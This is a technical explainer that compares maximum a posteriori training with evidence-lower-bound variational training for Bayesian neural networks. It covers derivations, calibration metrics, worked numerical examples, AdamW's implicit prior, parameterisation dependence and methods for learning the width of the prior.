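# Maximum a posteriori training versus evidence lower-bound training for Bayesian neural networks

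## What the two objectives compute

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. The prior distribution describes which weight values seem plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior, the updated distribution over the weights. The purpose is to get predictions with a usable measure of uncertainty. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that the more networks drawn from the distribution disagree about an input, the higher the uncertainty.

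Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, so practitioners use substitutes. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training searches for the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. Training a network with the usual penalty on large weights is already MAP training. Evidence lower bound (ELBO) training fits a simpler distribution to approximate the posterior. It needs more parameters and has noisier gradients than MAP training, so the comparison depends on what benefits the extra effort brings.

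### From a loss to the MAP objective

A neural network passes an input $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The weights $w$, often millions of them, are the numbers that multiply those values. The loss measures the network's error on the training examples. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly computing how the loss changes with each weight and moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

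The common losses have a probabilistic reading. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a model $p(y \mid x, w)$ that assigns a probability to each possible output. In classification, the usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In regression, the network's output $f_w(x)$ is the centre of a Gaussian. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ the negative log-probability is $(y - f_w(x))^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is squared error in another guise. The product of these probabilities over all the training examples is the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of the data $D$ under the weights $w$. Its negative logarithm is the total training loss:

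$$L(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Now add a prior $p(w)$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood: the probability the model gives the data after averaging over all weights under the prior. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum, $\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$. The evidence does not depend on any particular $w$, so it has no effect on where the maximum lies, and MAP training can ignore it:

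$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \big[\, L(w) - \log p(w) \,\big].$$

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty from the prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay. With a uniform prior, there is no penalty, and the method becomes maximum likelihood.

MAP training has a known weakness even when uncertainty estimates are not needed. The posterior density can peak in a region that holds very little of the total probability, especially when there are many weights. The peak also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Replacing a positive weight with its logarithm generally moves the peak, although the probability of every range of values stays the same.

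### From the evidence to the ELBO

MAP training can drop the evidence because it seeks only one weight setting. Anyone who wants the whole posterior needs that integral, and it runs over every possible setting of the weights at once. Variational inference, the method behind ELBO training, goes round the problem. It introduces an approximate posterior $q(w)$, a tractable distribution over the weights, and measures how far $q$ lies from another distribution $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

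$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over weights drawn from $q$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The derivation is short. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $w$, averaging it over $q$ leaves it unchanged. Bayes' rule, rearranged, says that $p(D) = p(D \mid w)\,p(w) / p(w \mid D)$ for every $w$. Put that inside the average, multiply and divide by $q(w)$, and split the logarithm:

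$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{q(w)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D))}.$$

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence because the gap between them is the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, which is never negative. The log evidence does not depend on $q$, so any increase in the ELBO during training reduces this divergence by the same amount. Training can therefore bring $q$ closer to the true posterior even though the posterior has no tractable formula.

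Separating the prior from the likelihood gives the form that people use in practice:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)).$$

The KL term here charges $q$ for differing from the prior, which is easy to compute with, and not from the posterior. Turned into a quantity to minimise, the objective is $\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))$, against $L(w) - \log p(w)$ for MAP. Expanding the KL term brings the two closer still:

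$$-\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,L(w) - \log p(w)\,\big] - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of its spread. The bracket is the MAP objective. ELBO training thus minimises the MAP objective averaged over a cloud of weights, with a reward for keeping the cloud wide. Without the reward, the best cloud would be a single point at the MAP weights. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, makes the connection from the other end: if $q$ puts all its probability on one finely rounded weight setting, the ELBO objective equals the MAP objective plus a constant that depends only on the rounding.

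The usual choice for $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight $w_j$ has its own mean $m_j$ and variance $s_j^2$ and all weights are independent. It has twice as many parameters to train as the plain network, as Blundell and colleagues note. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the KL term has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_j \left[ \frac{m_j^2 + s_j^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{1}{2} - \log \frac{s_j}{\tau} \right].$$

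The $m_j^2$ term is again weight decay, this time applied to the means. The logarithmic term grows without limit as $s_j$ approaches zero, which penalizes high precision about a weight. The expected loss has no closed form in a deep network, so training estimates it from sampled weights.

The ideas are older than their current names. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on network weights and outputs, and argued that the evidence automatically penalises over-complex models. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derived the ELBO objective from data compression. They imagined a sender who transmits a network's weights and its remaining errors to a receiver. Noisier weights take fewer bits to send, but the errors then take more, and the expected description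 length of the weights is the KL divergence between $q$ and the prior. They could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the coding trick to Wallace in 1990 and point out that the same quantity is both a code length and a bound on the evidence. Graves replaced the exact calculation with sampling, which made the method usable with most network architectures. Blundell and colleagues then removed a bias from Graves's gradients and allowed non-Gaussian priors.

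### Predictions and how to score them

A full Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior: $p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$. MAP training replaces the integral with the output of one network, which can change the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose only three classifiers are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable one labels a loan as risky, and the other two label it as safe. MAP training selects the most probable classifier, so the prediction is "risky", while the posterior average gives "safe" a probability of 0.6.

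A network trained on the ELBO can make predictions in two ways. Posterior averaging draws several networks from $q$, runs each one, and averages their outputs. Mean prediction sets the weights to the mean of $q$ and runs the network once, so it takes the same compute as a MAP prediction. Graves found that mean prediction worked well in practice, at least for mean-field Gaussians, but it discards the variances learned in training. A result reported for "the ELBO model" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prediction produced it.

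Posterior averaging is appealing mostly for its calibration, the match between predicted probability and actual frequency. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) gives a test: if a model assigns a label probability 0.3 on a set of inputs, about 30 per cent of those inputs should have that label. In practice, most measurements cover only the label the model rates most probable.

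Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this to one number. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure. Sort $N$ held-out predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \,\big|\, \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \,\big|.$$

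Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other 40 in a bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.70. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. ECE penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and it does not measure accuracy. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class with confidence 0.1 has an ECE of zero, because its accuracy is also 0.1.

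Negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data does not have that weakness. It is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the test examples, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class contributes 0.11 nats, 0.5 contributes 0.69, and 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. NLL is also a strictly proper scoring rule. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) explains this as a score that only the true distribution optimises. However, NLL mixes accuracy with calibration, so a change in it does not show which one changed. Most papers therefore report both measures.

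*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the method of prediction can affect calibration. An image classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser that fits a mean-field Gaussian $q$ by maximising the ELBO. Predicting with the mean of $q$ gave 74.5 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.152. Averaging predictions over 64 draws from the same $q$ raised accuracy only slightly, to 75.1 per cent, but reduced the ECE by a factor of seven, to 0.021.

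### One weight, four observations

We can calculate the same effect by hand in a model with a single weight. Let $y = wx + \text{noise}$, with noise variance 1 and prior $w \sim N(0, 1)$. The four observations, all at $x = 1$, are $y = 1, 2, 2, 3$, with mean 2.

MAP training minimises $\tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - w)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $5w = 8$, so $w = 1.6$. Without the prior term $\tfrac12 w^2$, the minimum would be at $w = 2$, so the prior moves the estimate a fifth of the way to zero.

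For ELBO training, take $q = N(m, s^2)$. The average of $(y_i - w)^2$ over $q$ is $(y_i - m)^2 + s^2$, so four observations contribute $2s^2$ to the expected loss. Adding the KL term, and leaving out constants, the objective is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - m)^2 + \tfrac12 m^2 + \tfrac52 s^2 - \tfrac12 \log s^2.$$

The part in $m$ is exactly the MAP objective, so $m = 1.6$. The part in $s^2$ has its minimum where $\tfrac52 = 1/(2s^2)$, which gives $s^2 = 0.2$. The true posterior in this model is Gaussian with the same mean and variance, so the ELBO equals the log evidence, −7.08 nats. Narrowing $q$ to a variance of 0.01 around the same mean lowers the ELBO to −8.10 nats. The difference of 1.02 nats is the KL divergence from the narrowed $q$ to the posterior.

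The two methods differ in their predictive variance away from the data. At $x = 3$ both predict 4.8, but the MAP prediction has variance 1, which is all noise. Posterior averaging adds $3^2 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ for uncertainty about the weight, for a total of 2.8. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the noise part data uncertainty, which more observations cannot reduce, and the rest model uncertainty, which they can. Model uncertainty grows here as $x$ moves away from zero. The total variance is 1.2 at $x = 1$ and 21 at $x = 10$, while the MAP variance stays at 1 everywhere. Mean prediction also has variance 1 everywhere, because in this model it is the same as the MAP prediction.

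If the prior and the noise model are right, the MAP predictor's 95 per cent interval at $x = 3$ contains the outcome only about 76 per cent of the time. Its expected NLL there is 2.32, against 1.93 for posterior averaging. Posterior averaging gives a wider prediction with the same centre, so its NLL is slightly higher for outcomes near the centre and much lower for outcomes far from it. An observation of 5, close to the centre, gives an NLL of 0.94 for the MAP predictor and 1.44 for posterior averaging. For an observation of 8, the values are 6.04 and 3.26.

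### How the centres can part

The two centres agreed in that example because the model is linear. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, write out the general linear case: the expected squared error is the error at the mean weights plus a variance term that does not contain the mean. Averaging over $q$ then adds a cost for spread and has no say in where the centre goes. Deep networks lack this property. Take one weight with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and expand the loss around $m$. The slope term averages to zero, because deviations to either side cancel, and the first term to survive involves the curvature:

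$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] \approx L(m) + \tfrac12 L''(m)\, s^2.$$

With many independent weights, the extra loss is half the sum of each weight's curvature times its variance. *G-TRACER* (2023) uses the same expansion to design an optimiser that penalises curvature.

Now suppose the loss has two minima equally far from zero, with the same prior density. One is sharp, with loss 0 and curvature 100. The other is flat, with loss 0.3 and curvature 1. If MAP training finds both, it selects the sharp one because its loss is lower. For ELBO training, suppose the standard deviation is fixed at 0.1. The expected loss is $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ at the sharp minimum and $0.3 + \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.305$ at the flat one. The KL term is the same at both, so the ELBO is higher at the flat minimum. Below a standard deviation of about 0.078, the sharp minimum is better under both objectives.

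The flat minimum still has the lower objective when training chooses the variance. With a prior variance of 1, the best variance at a minimum with curvature $h$ is $1/(h+1)$, and the objective, excluding the shared distance penalty, is $L + \tfrac12 \log(h+1)$. This equals 2.31 for the sharp minimum and 0.65 for the flat one. A sharp minimum requires a narrow $q$, which increases the KL term. But enough data can reverse the ordering. If every observation is repeated eight times, the loss gap grows from 0.3 to 2.4 nats, while the flat minimum's advantage from lower curvature grows only from 1.96 to 2.24, so the sharp minimum has the lower objective. If the standard deviation were still fixed at 0.1, both expected losses would grow eightfold and the flat minimum would stay ahead.

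The MAP estimate and the centre of the fitted $q$ can also differ within a single valley of the loss. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) describes a minimum right next to a steep wall. A point estimate can sit at that minimum, but a distribution centred there would place some of its probability on the wall, so the centre of the fitted $q$ shifts towards the gentler side.

Graves ran a fairly clean early test of the effect on a real network, trained for phoneme recognition. With a uniform prior, plain maximum likelihood gave an error rate of 27.1 per cent. Training the same network, also with a uniform prior, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.075 on the weights gave 25.4 per cent. Adding this noise amounts to minimising the expected loss under a $q$ of fixed width. Learning the variances too, under a Gaussian prior, gave 23.8 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent for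 MAP training with a Gaussian prior. This last comparison is less clean because the ELBO network needed no validation set for early stopping and so trained on 184 more utterances.

Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured curvature directly in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*. They trained three kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 image set, each with ordinary gradient descent and with a $q$ of fixed width. The versions with a $q$ ended at flatter solutions and had higher test accuracy. Some of the flatness comes from noise in the gradients rather than from the curvature term in the objective. Marusic and colleagues found that estimating the expected loss from fewer weight samples led to flatter minima, although the number of samples does not change the expected loss itself.

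Another reason for caution about flatness itself is that it depends on the units of the weights. Rescaling a weight changes the curvature without changing what the network computes, so "noise of standard deviation 0.1" means something different in each parameterisation. A flat minimum can also lose its advantage under the prior if it is farther from zero than a sharp one. The two minima above were constructed to be equally far from zero. At a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, the flat one leads by only 0.195 nats, and under a prior of variance 1 it loses that lead once its squared distance from zero exceeds the sharp one's by 0.39. Under a prior of variance 0.1, an excess of 0.039 is enough.

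## Setting the prior

Most practitioners use a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with one variance $\tau^2$ for all the weights or one for each layer. The same prior can have quite different effects under the two objectives, because MAP training uses only the prior's density at a single point, while ELBO training compares the whole prior with the whole of $q$.

### A Gaussian prior as a penalty

For one weight, the negative log density of the prior $N(0, \tau^2)$ is

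$$-\log p(w) = \frac{w^2}{2\tau^2} + \tfrac12 \log(2\pi\tau^2).$$

If $\tau$ is fixed, the second term is a constant, and MAP training minimises $L(w) + \sum_j w_j^2 / 2\tau^2$. The added term is the penalty on squared weights (L2 penalty) from the previous section. A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives a penalty on absolute values (L1 penalty) instead. A Gaussian centred on $\mu$ rather than zero gives $(w - \mu)^2/2\tau^2$. This is useful for fine-tuning, where $\mu$ can be the weight's value in a network already trained on another task.

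Software usually minimises the average loss over the $N$ training examples plus $\tfrac{\delta}{2} \sum_j w_j^2$, where $\delta$ is the weight-decay coefficient. Dividing the MAP objective by $N$ shows that $\delta = 1/(N\tau^2)$. With 50,000 examples, a coefficient of 0.0005 corresponds to a prior variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. With 5,000 examples, the same coefficient corresponds to a variance of 0.4. Collecting more data without changing the coefficient therefore narrows the prior.

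In ELBO training the prior enters through the KL term. For one weight with $q = N(m, s^2)$, the formula from the previous section is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left[\frac{m^2 + s^2}{\tau^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}\right].$$

The derivative of the KL term with respect to $m$ is $m/\tau^2$, and that of the MAP penalty with respect to $w$ is $w/\tau^2$. Both objectives therefore shrink the centre towards zero equally strongly. The KL term's derivative with respect to $s^2$ is $\tfrac12(1/\tau^2 - 1/s^2)$, which has no counterpart in MAP training. It is negative whenever $q$ is narrower than the prior, so minimising the KL term increases the spread towards $\tau$.

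Narrowing $q$ can easily add more to the KL penalty than shifting its mean does. For each weight, moving the mean one prior standard deviation from zero adds 0.5 nats, while narrowing $q$ to a tenth of the prior's width adds 1.81 nats and narrowing it to a hundredth adds 4.11. A network has millions of weights, so the total penalty can exceed the improvement in fit to the data.

The two objectives also differ in how they treat a weight that has no effect on the loss, perhaps because its input is always zero in the training data. MAP training sets the weight to zero and then makes predictions as if that value were known. ELBO training gives it the prior distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, so it adds nothing to the KL term. If the input becomes active after deployment, predictions averaged over the posterior will reflect the uncertainty about that weight, unlike the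 MAP prediction.

### Weight decay in AdamW

With plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty is equivalent to weight decay. The penalty adds $\delta w$ to the loss gradient $g$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $w - \eta(g + \delta w) = (1 - \eta\delta)w - \eta g$. Each step therefore shrinks the weight by a fixed proportion, $\eta\delta$, and subtracts the usual gradient term.

Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, breaks this equivalence. It keeps a running average $\hat g$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. An L2 penalty goes through that division together with the loss, so weights with large gradients shrink more slowly. AdamW keeps the shrinkage outside the division:

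$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} - \eta\,\delta\, w,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All weights now shrink at the same rate. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced the method, proves that for adaptive optimisers no L2 coefficient reproduces this kind of decay.

AdamW training settles where the two terms of its update cancel, which, ignoring $\epsilon$, is where $\hat g + \delta\sqrt{\hat v}\,w = 0$. A MAP solution with penalty strength $\delta\sqrt{\hat v}$ on that weight would satisfy the same equation. AdamW therefore behaves roughly like MAP training with a separate Gaussian prior for each weight, of variance $1/(N\delta\sqrt{\hat v})$. If one weight's typical gradient is 100 times another's, the standard deviation of its implied prior is ten times smaller.

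A real prior describes beliefs held before seeing the data, so it cannot depend on the gradients. Near the end of training, most of $\hat v$ comes from the random choice of examples in each minibatch, the small sample of data used for one step. Quadrupling the batch size therefore roughly halves $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and doubles the implied prior variance, without any change in beliefs about the weights.

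Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty does not have this problem. The division changes how fast each weight moves but, apart from noise, not where it stops, which is still a stationary point of the MAP objective. AdamW nevertheless tends to work better and has become the standard choice. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that the reason is not well understood and proposes an explanation unrelated to priors, which is that AdamW keeps the rate at which weight vectors change direction similar across the network.

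In MAP training, the discrepancy matters mainly when someone needs to know which prior the weights came from. In ELBO training, decoupled decay on the means of $q$ replaces the quadratic part of the KL term with a different penalty, while the part that depends on $s$ still uses the original prior. Training therefore no longer optimises the ELBO for any fixed prior.

### Dependence on the parameterisation

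A probability density is probability per unit of some coordinate. Stretching or compressing the coordinate changes the density and can move its peak. Take a weight with the prior $w \sim N(0,1)$, and suppose that the software stores $u = \exp(w)$ instead, as it might for a quantity that has to be positive. The change-of-variables rule multiplies the density by $|dw/du| = 1/u$:

$$\log p(u) = -\tfrac12(\ln u)^2 - \ln u + \text{const} = -\tfrac12 w^2 - w + \text{const}.$$

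The density over $u = e^w$ peaks at $u \approx 0.37$, or $w = -1$, while the density over $w$ peaks at $w = 0$, or $u = 1$. The probability that $u$ is below 1 is one half under both. The peak moves because the exponential maps low values of $w$ to short intervals of $u$, which raises the probability per unit of $u$ there.

The discrepancy shrinks with more data. With $n$ observations of $w$, each with noise variance 1 and averaging 1, the MAP estimate is $n/(n+1)$ in the first coordinate and $(n-1)/(n+1)$ in the second. The estimates are 0.5 and 0 after one observation, and 0.99 and 0.98 after 99. But large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many of their weights may stay close to the one-observation case.

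Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, uses a coin to show that the peaks of a prior depend on how its parameter is expressed. A common prior for the probability $\theta$ of heads, the Beta(½, ½) distribution, has peaks at 0 and 1. Expressed as a density over $\arcsin\theta$, the same prior peaks only at $\theta = 0$, and as a density over $1/\theta$, it peaks only at $\theta = 1$. Dividing the density by a volume factor from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of outcomes responds to the parameter, removes this ambiguity. For this coin the result is flat, so the prior has no preferred value.

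Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, tested how the choice of parameterisation affects a fitted curve. They fitted a weighted sum of fixed bumps, with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, to noisy observations of a simple function. They ran MAP training once on the weights $\theta$ and once on the inverted weights $1/\theta$, transforming the prior correctly. In terms of $\theta$, the second run maximised the likelihood times $\theta^2 \exp(-\theta^2/2)$. This last factor is zero at $\theta = 0$ and largest at $\theta = \pm\sqrt2$. The first run gave small weights and a smooth curve, while the second kept the weights away from zero, used more of the bumps and gave a rougher curve.

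The choice of coordinate can completely determine the MAP estimate. For any target $\theta_0$, the coordinate $(\theta - \theta_0)^3$ compresses the region around $\theta_0$ so much that the density at $\theta_0$ is infinite. MAP training in that coordinate therefore returns $\theta_0$ whatever the data are.

Nobody trains networks in such a coordinate, and Qiu and colleagues themselves ask how much the problem matters in practice, given that architectures and training methods have developed together around the standard parameterisation. That seems a fair defence of MAP training as a practical method, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that MAP training finds the most probable network.

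#### Maximising over functions

Since predictions depend on the function that the network computes, one remedy is to look for the most probable function. Qiu and colleagues develop an approach that Wolpert proposed in 1993, and maximise

$$\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \tfrac12 \log\det \mathcal{J}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_\theta(x)^\top J_\theta(x)\big].$$

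Here $J_\theta(x)$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs at input $x$ with respect to the parameters. The extra term corrects for how much the parameterisation stretches or compresses the space of functions. It also favours parameter values where small changes barely affect the outputs, so training tends to find flat minima.

On a synthetic regression problem, the function-space method found more probable functions than ordinary MAP training and had lower test error. Its training error stayed near 0.1, the true noise level, while ordinary MAP training fitted the noise when data were scarce. The conditions were favourable because the prior, noise level and input distribution all matched the process that generated the data. When the assumed noise was ten times too large, the function-space method underfitted badly, while ordinary MAP training was barely affected.

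In a neural network, if two hidden units have identical weights, some changes to the parameters have no effect on the outputs, so the determinant is zero and the objective is infinite, regardless of the data. Almost every architecture has such points, because swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. The determinant also takes a lot of computation for a large network. Finally, someone has to choose the distribution of inputs $x$, so the method replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

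Qiu and colleagues remove the infinities by replacing the single function with a narrow distribution of functions, a small step towards ELBO training. For large networks they simplify the correction to a penalty on how much the outputs change when small Gaussian noise is added to the weights. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with ordinary MAP had an accuracy of 95.4 per cent and an ECE of 0.025. With the penalty, accuracy was about the same, and the ECE fell to 0.022 when the penalty was estimated from 8 inputs per step and to 0.012 with 512. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the ECE did not improve. The method therefore improves calibration on some data, but it is only a rough approximation to finding the most probable function.

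Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, use a method that needs less computation. They penalise the network's outputs at a chosen set of inputs, which pulls the predictions there towards a simple default. The penalty works as part of a prior in both MAP and ELBO training, and lets the modeller express a preference about predictions directly. MAP training still depends on the parameterisation, because it maximises a density over weights.

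#### What changes for the ELBO

The KL divergence between two distributions stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio $q/p$. The expected log-likelihood also stays the same, since the sampled networks are the same. So a given $q$ has the same ELBO in every coordinate system.

Changing the parameterization can change the set of distributions that training searches. A Gaussian over $w$ becomes a log-normal distribution over $u = \exp(w)$. If the practitioner transforms the whole family in this way, the fitted $q$ describes the same networks as before. Fitting a new Gaussian directly to $u$ gives a different approximation. It fails in this example because every Gaussian gives some probability to negative $u$, where the prior has none, so the KL divergence is infinite.

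MAP training is more stable than ELBO training under some changes of coordinates. Rotating the weight space multiplies the density by a constant, so the MAP solution stays where it was. A mean-field Gaussian, however, treats the weights as independent along the current axes, so its fit can change when the axes rotate. If the posterior over two weights is Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the ELBO of the best mean-field $q$ is 0.83 nats below the log evidence. Rotating by 45 degrees removes both the correlation and the gap. If the variational family contains the exact posterior in both coordinate systems, the best ELBO fit is the same in both. MAP training has no such guarantee for coordinate changes in general, even when the optimiser finds the exact maximum.

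A more common mistake, which affects both methods, is to change the coordinates and then put a standard Gaussian prior on the new ones. This changes the model itself, and no choice of objective can correct it.

### Scale-invariant layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. If such a layer follows a set of weights, multiplying all those weights by a positive constant $c$ has no effect on the output, so $L(cw) = L(w)$. The Gaussian penalty, however, becomes $c^2\sum_j w_j^2/2\tau^2$. Each halving of the weights therefore removes three quarters of the remaining penalty without changing the fit.

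The MAP objective for these weights therefore has no minimum. It keeps falling as the weights approach zero, where the normalisation would divide by zero. Programmers add a small constant to the divisor for numerical safety, which may create a minimum at very small weights, but the position of that minimum then depends on the constant. The prior also does not affect which function is best, since any function these weights can express remains available at almost no penalty.

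Weight decay still affects training, by another route. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is at right angles to the weight vector, so every gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. Decay makes it shorter. Let $r$ be the vector's length and $G$ the size the gradient would have at length 1; the actual gradient has size $G/r$. In plain gradient descent the two effects balance when

$$2\eta\delta\, r^2 = \frac{\eta^2 G^2}{r^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r^4 = \frac{\eta G^2}{2\delta}.$$

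At that length, each step turns the vector through an angle of about $\sqrt{2\eta\delta}$, so the decay coefficient $\delta$ is in effect a second learning rate. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees.

*Rotational Equilibrium* analyses this balance for several optimisers. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the equilibrium length and turning rate depend on the size of the gradients, but under AdamW they do not. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that lowering the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate keeps the lengths of weights and gradients more stable. This is consistent with the formula above, because $r$ depends on the ratio $\eta/\delta$, which such a schedule holds constant. The schedule makes sense for controlling an optimiser, but it would be odd as a statement of prior belief,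 since the prior would widen during training.

ELBO training does have a best scale here. Multiplying both the means and the standard deviations of $q$ by $c$ leaves the expected loss unchanged. In the KL term the quadratic part shrinks, but the logarithmic part grows by $\ln(1/c)$ for each weight. For a layer with $d$ weights, the total is smallest when

$$\frac1d\sum_j (m_j^2 + s_j^2) = \tau^2.$$

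The prior variance then affects only the size of the weights. Doubling $\tau$ doubles every mean and standard deviation but leaves the predictions unchanged. At the best scale, the layer's KL term depends only on the width of each weight's distribution relative to the typical size of the weights, which is the only property of these weights that can affect the output.

### Learning the width of the prior

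For other layers the choice of $\tau$ matters. MAP practitioners usually train with several values and keep the one that does best on validation data. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, used a typical grid for their MAP baseline, with decay coefficients from 0.01 down to 0.000001, and zero. With 50,000 examples, the nonzero coefficients correspond to prior standard deviations from 0.045 to 4.5, and zero corresponds to no prior.

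It would be cheaper to learn $\tau$ along with the weights, but MAP training cannot do this. If the objective leaves out the normalising constant of the prior, the best $\tau$ is infinite, since that removes the penalty. With the constant included, the objective is

$$L(w) + \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac d2 \ln \tau^2.$$

For fixed weights, the best $\tau^2$ is the average squared weight. Substituting this value gives $L(w) + \tfrac d2 \ln\big(\tfrac1d\sum_j w_j^2\big)$ plus a constant, and this sum decreases without limit as the weights approach zero. At the joint maximum, therefore, all the weights and the prior variance are zero.

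The data cannot prevent the weights and $\tau$ from shrinking towards zero. Consider a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes. Guessing every class with equal probability gives a total data loss of $50{,}000 \times \ln 10$, or about 115,000 nats, so shrinking the weights to zero can raise the loss by roughly that much at most. Dividing all the weights and $\tau$ by ten lowers the rest of the objective by 2.3 million nats, and doing so again lowers it by the same amount. An optimiser may get stuck in a local minimum before the weights reach zero, but the result then depends on which minimum it found.

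With the ELBO the same calculation is harmless. Only the KL term contains $\tau$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\tau^2 = \frac1d \sum_j (m_j^2 + s_j^2).$$

The best prior variance is the average squared mean of $q$ plus its average variance. Narrowing the prior can no longer improve the objective without limit, because $q$ has to narrow with it and the logarithmic term penalizes a narrow $q$. The KL term is never negative, and neither is the expected loss in classification, so the classification objective cannot fall below zero. If the prior is centred at $\mu$ instead of zero, $(m_j - \mu_j)^2$ replaces $m_j^2$.

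#### Why early attempts failed

Learning the prior can produce a worse network even when the objective is finite. Blundell and colleagues tried to learn the prior's parameters by gradient descent on the ELBO and report that this gave worse results, but they published no comparison. They suggest that because a prior has few parameters, it can change much faster than the millions of parameters in $q$. In their explanation, the prior fits the poor initial weights early in training, and the KL term then penalizes moving the weights away from those values.

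"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" uses a prior that stays fixed during training. It is a mixture of two zero-centred Gaussians, one wide and one very narrow, with settings chosen by cross-validation where possible. The narrow component pulls small weights strongly towards zero, while the wide one leaves large weights fairly free. The KL term for this mixture has no simple formula, so the paper estimates it from the same weight samples as the loss.

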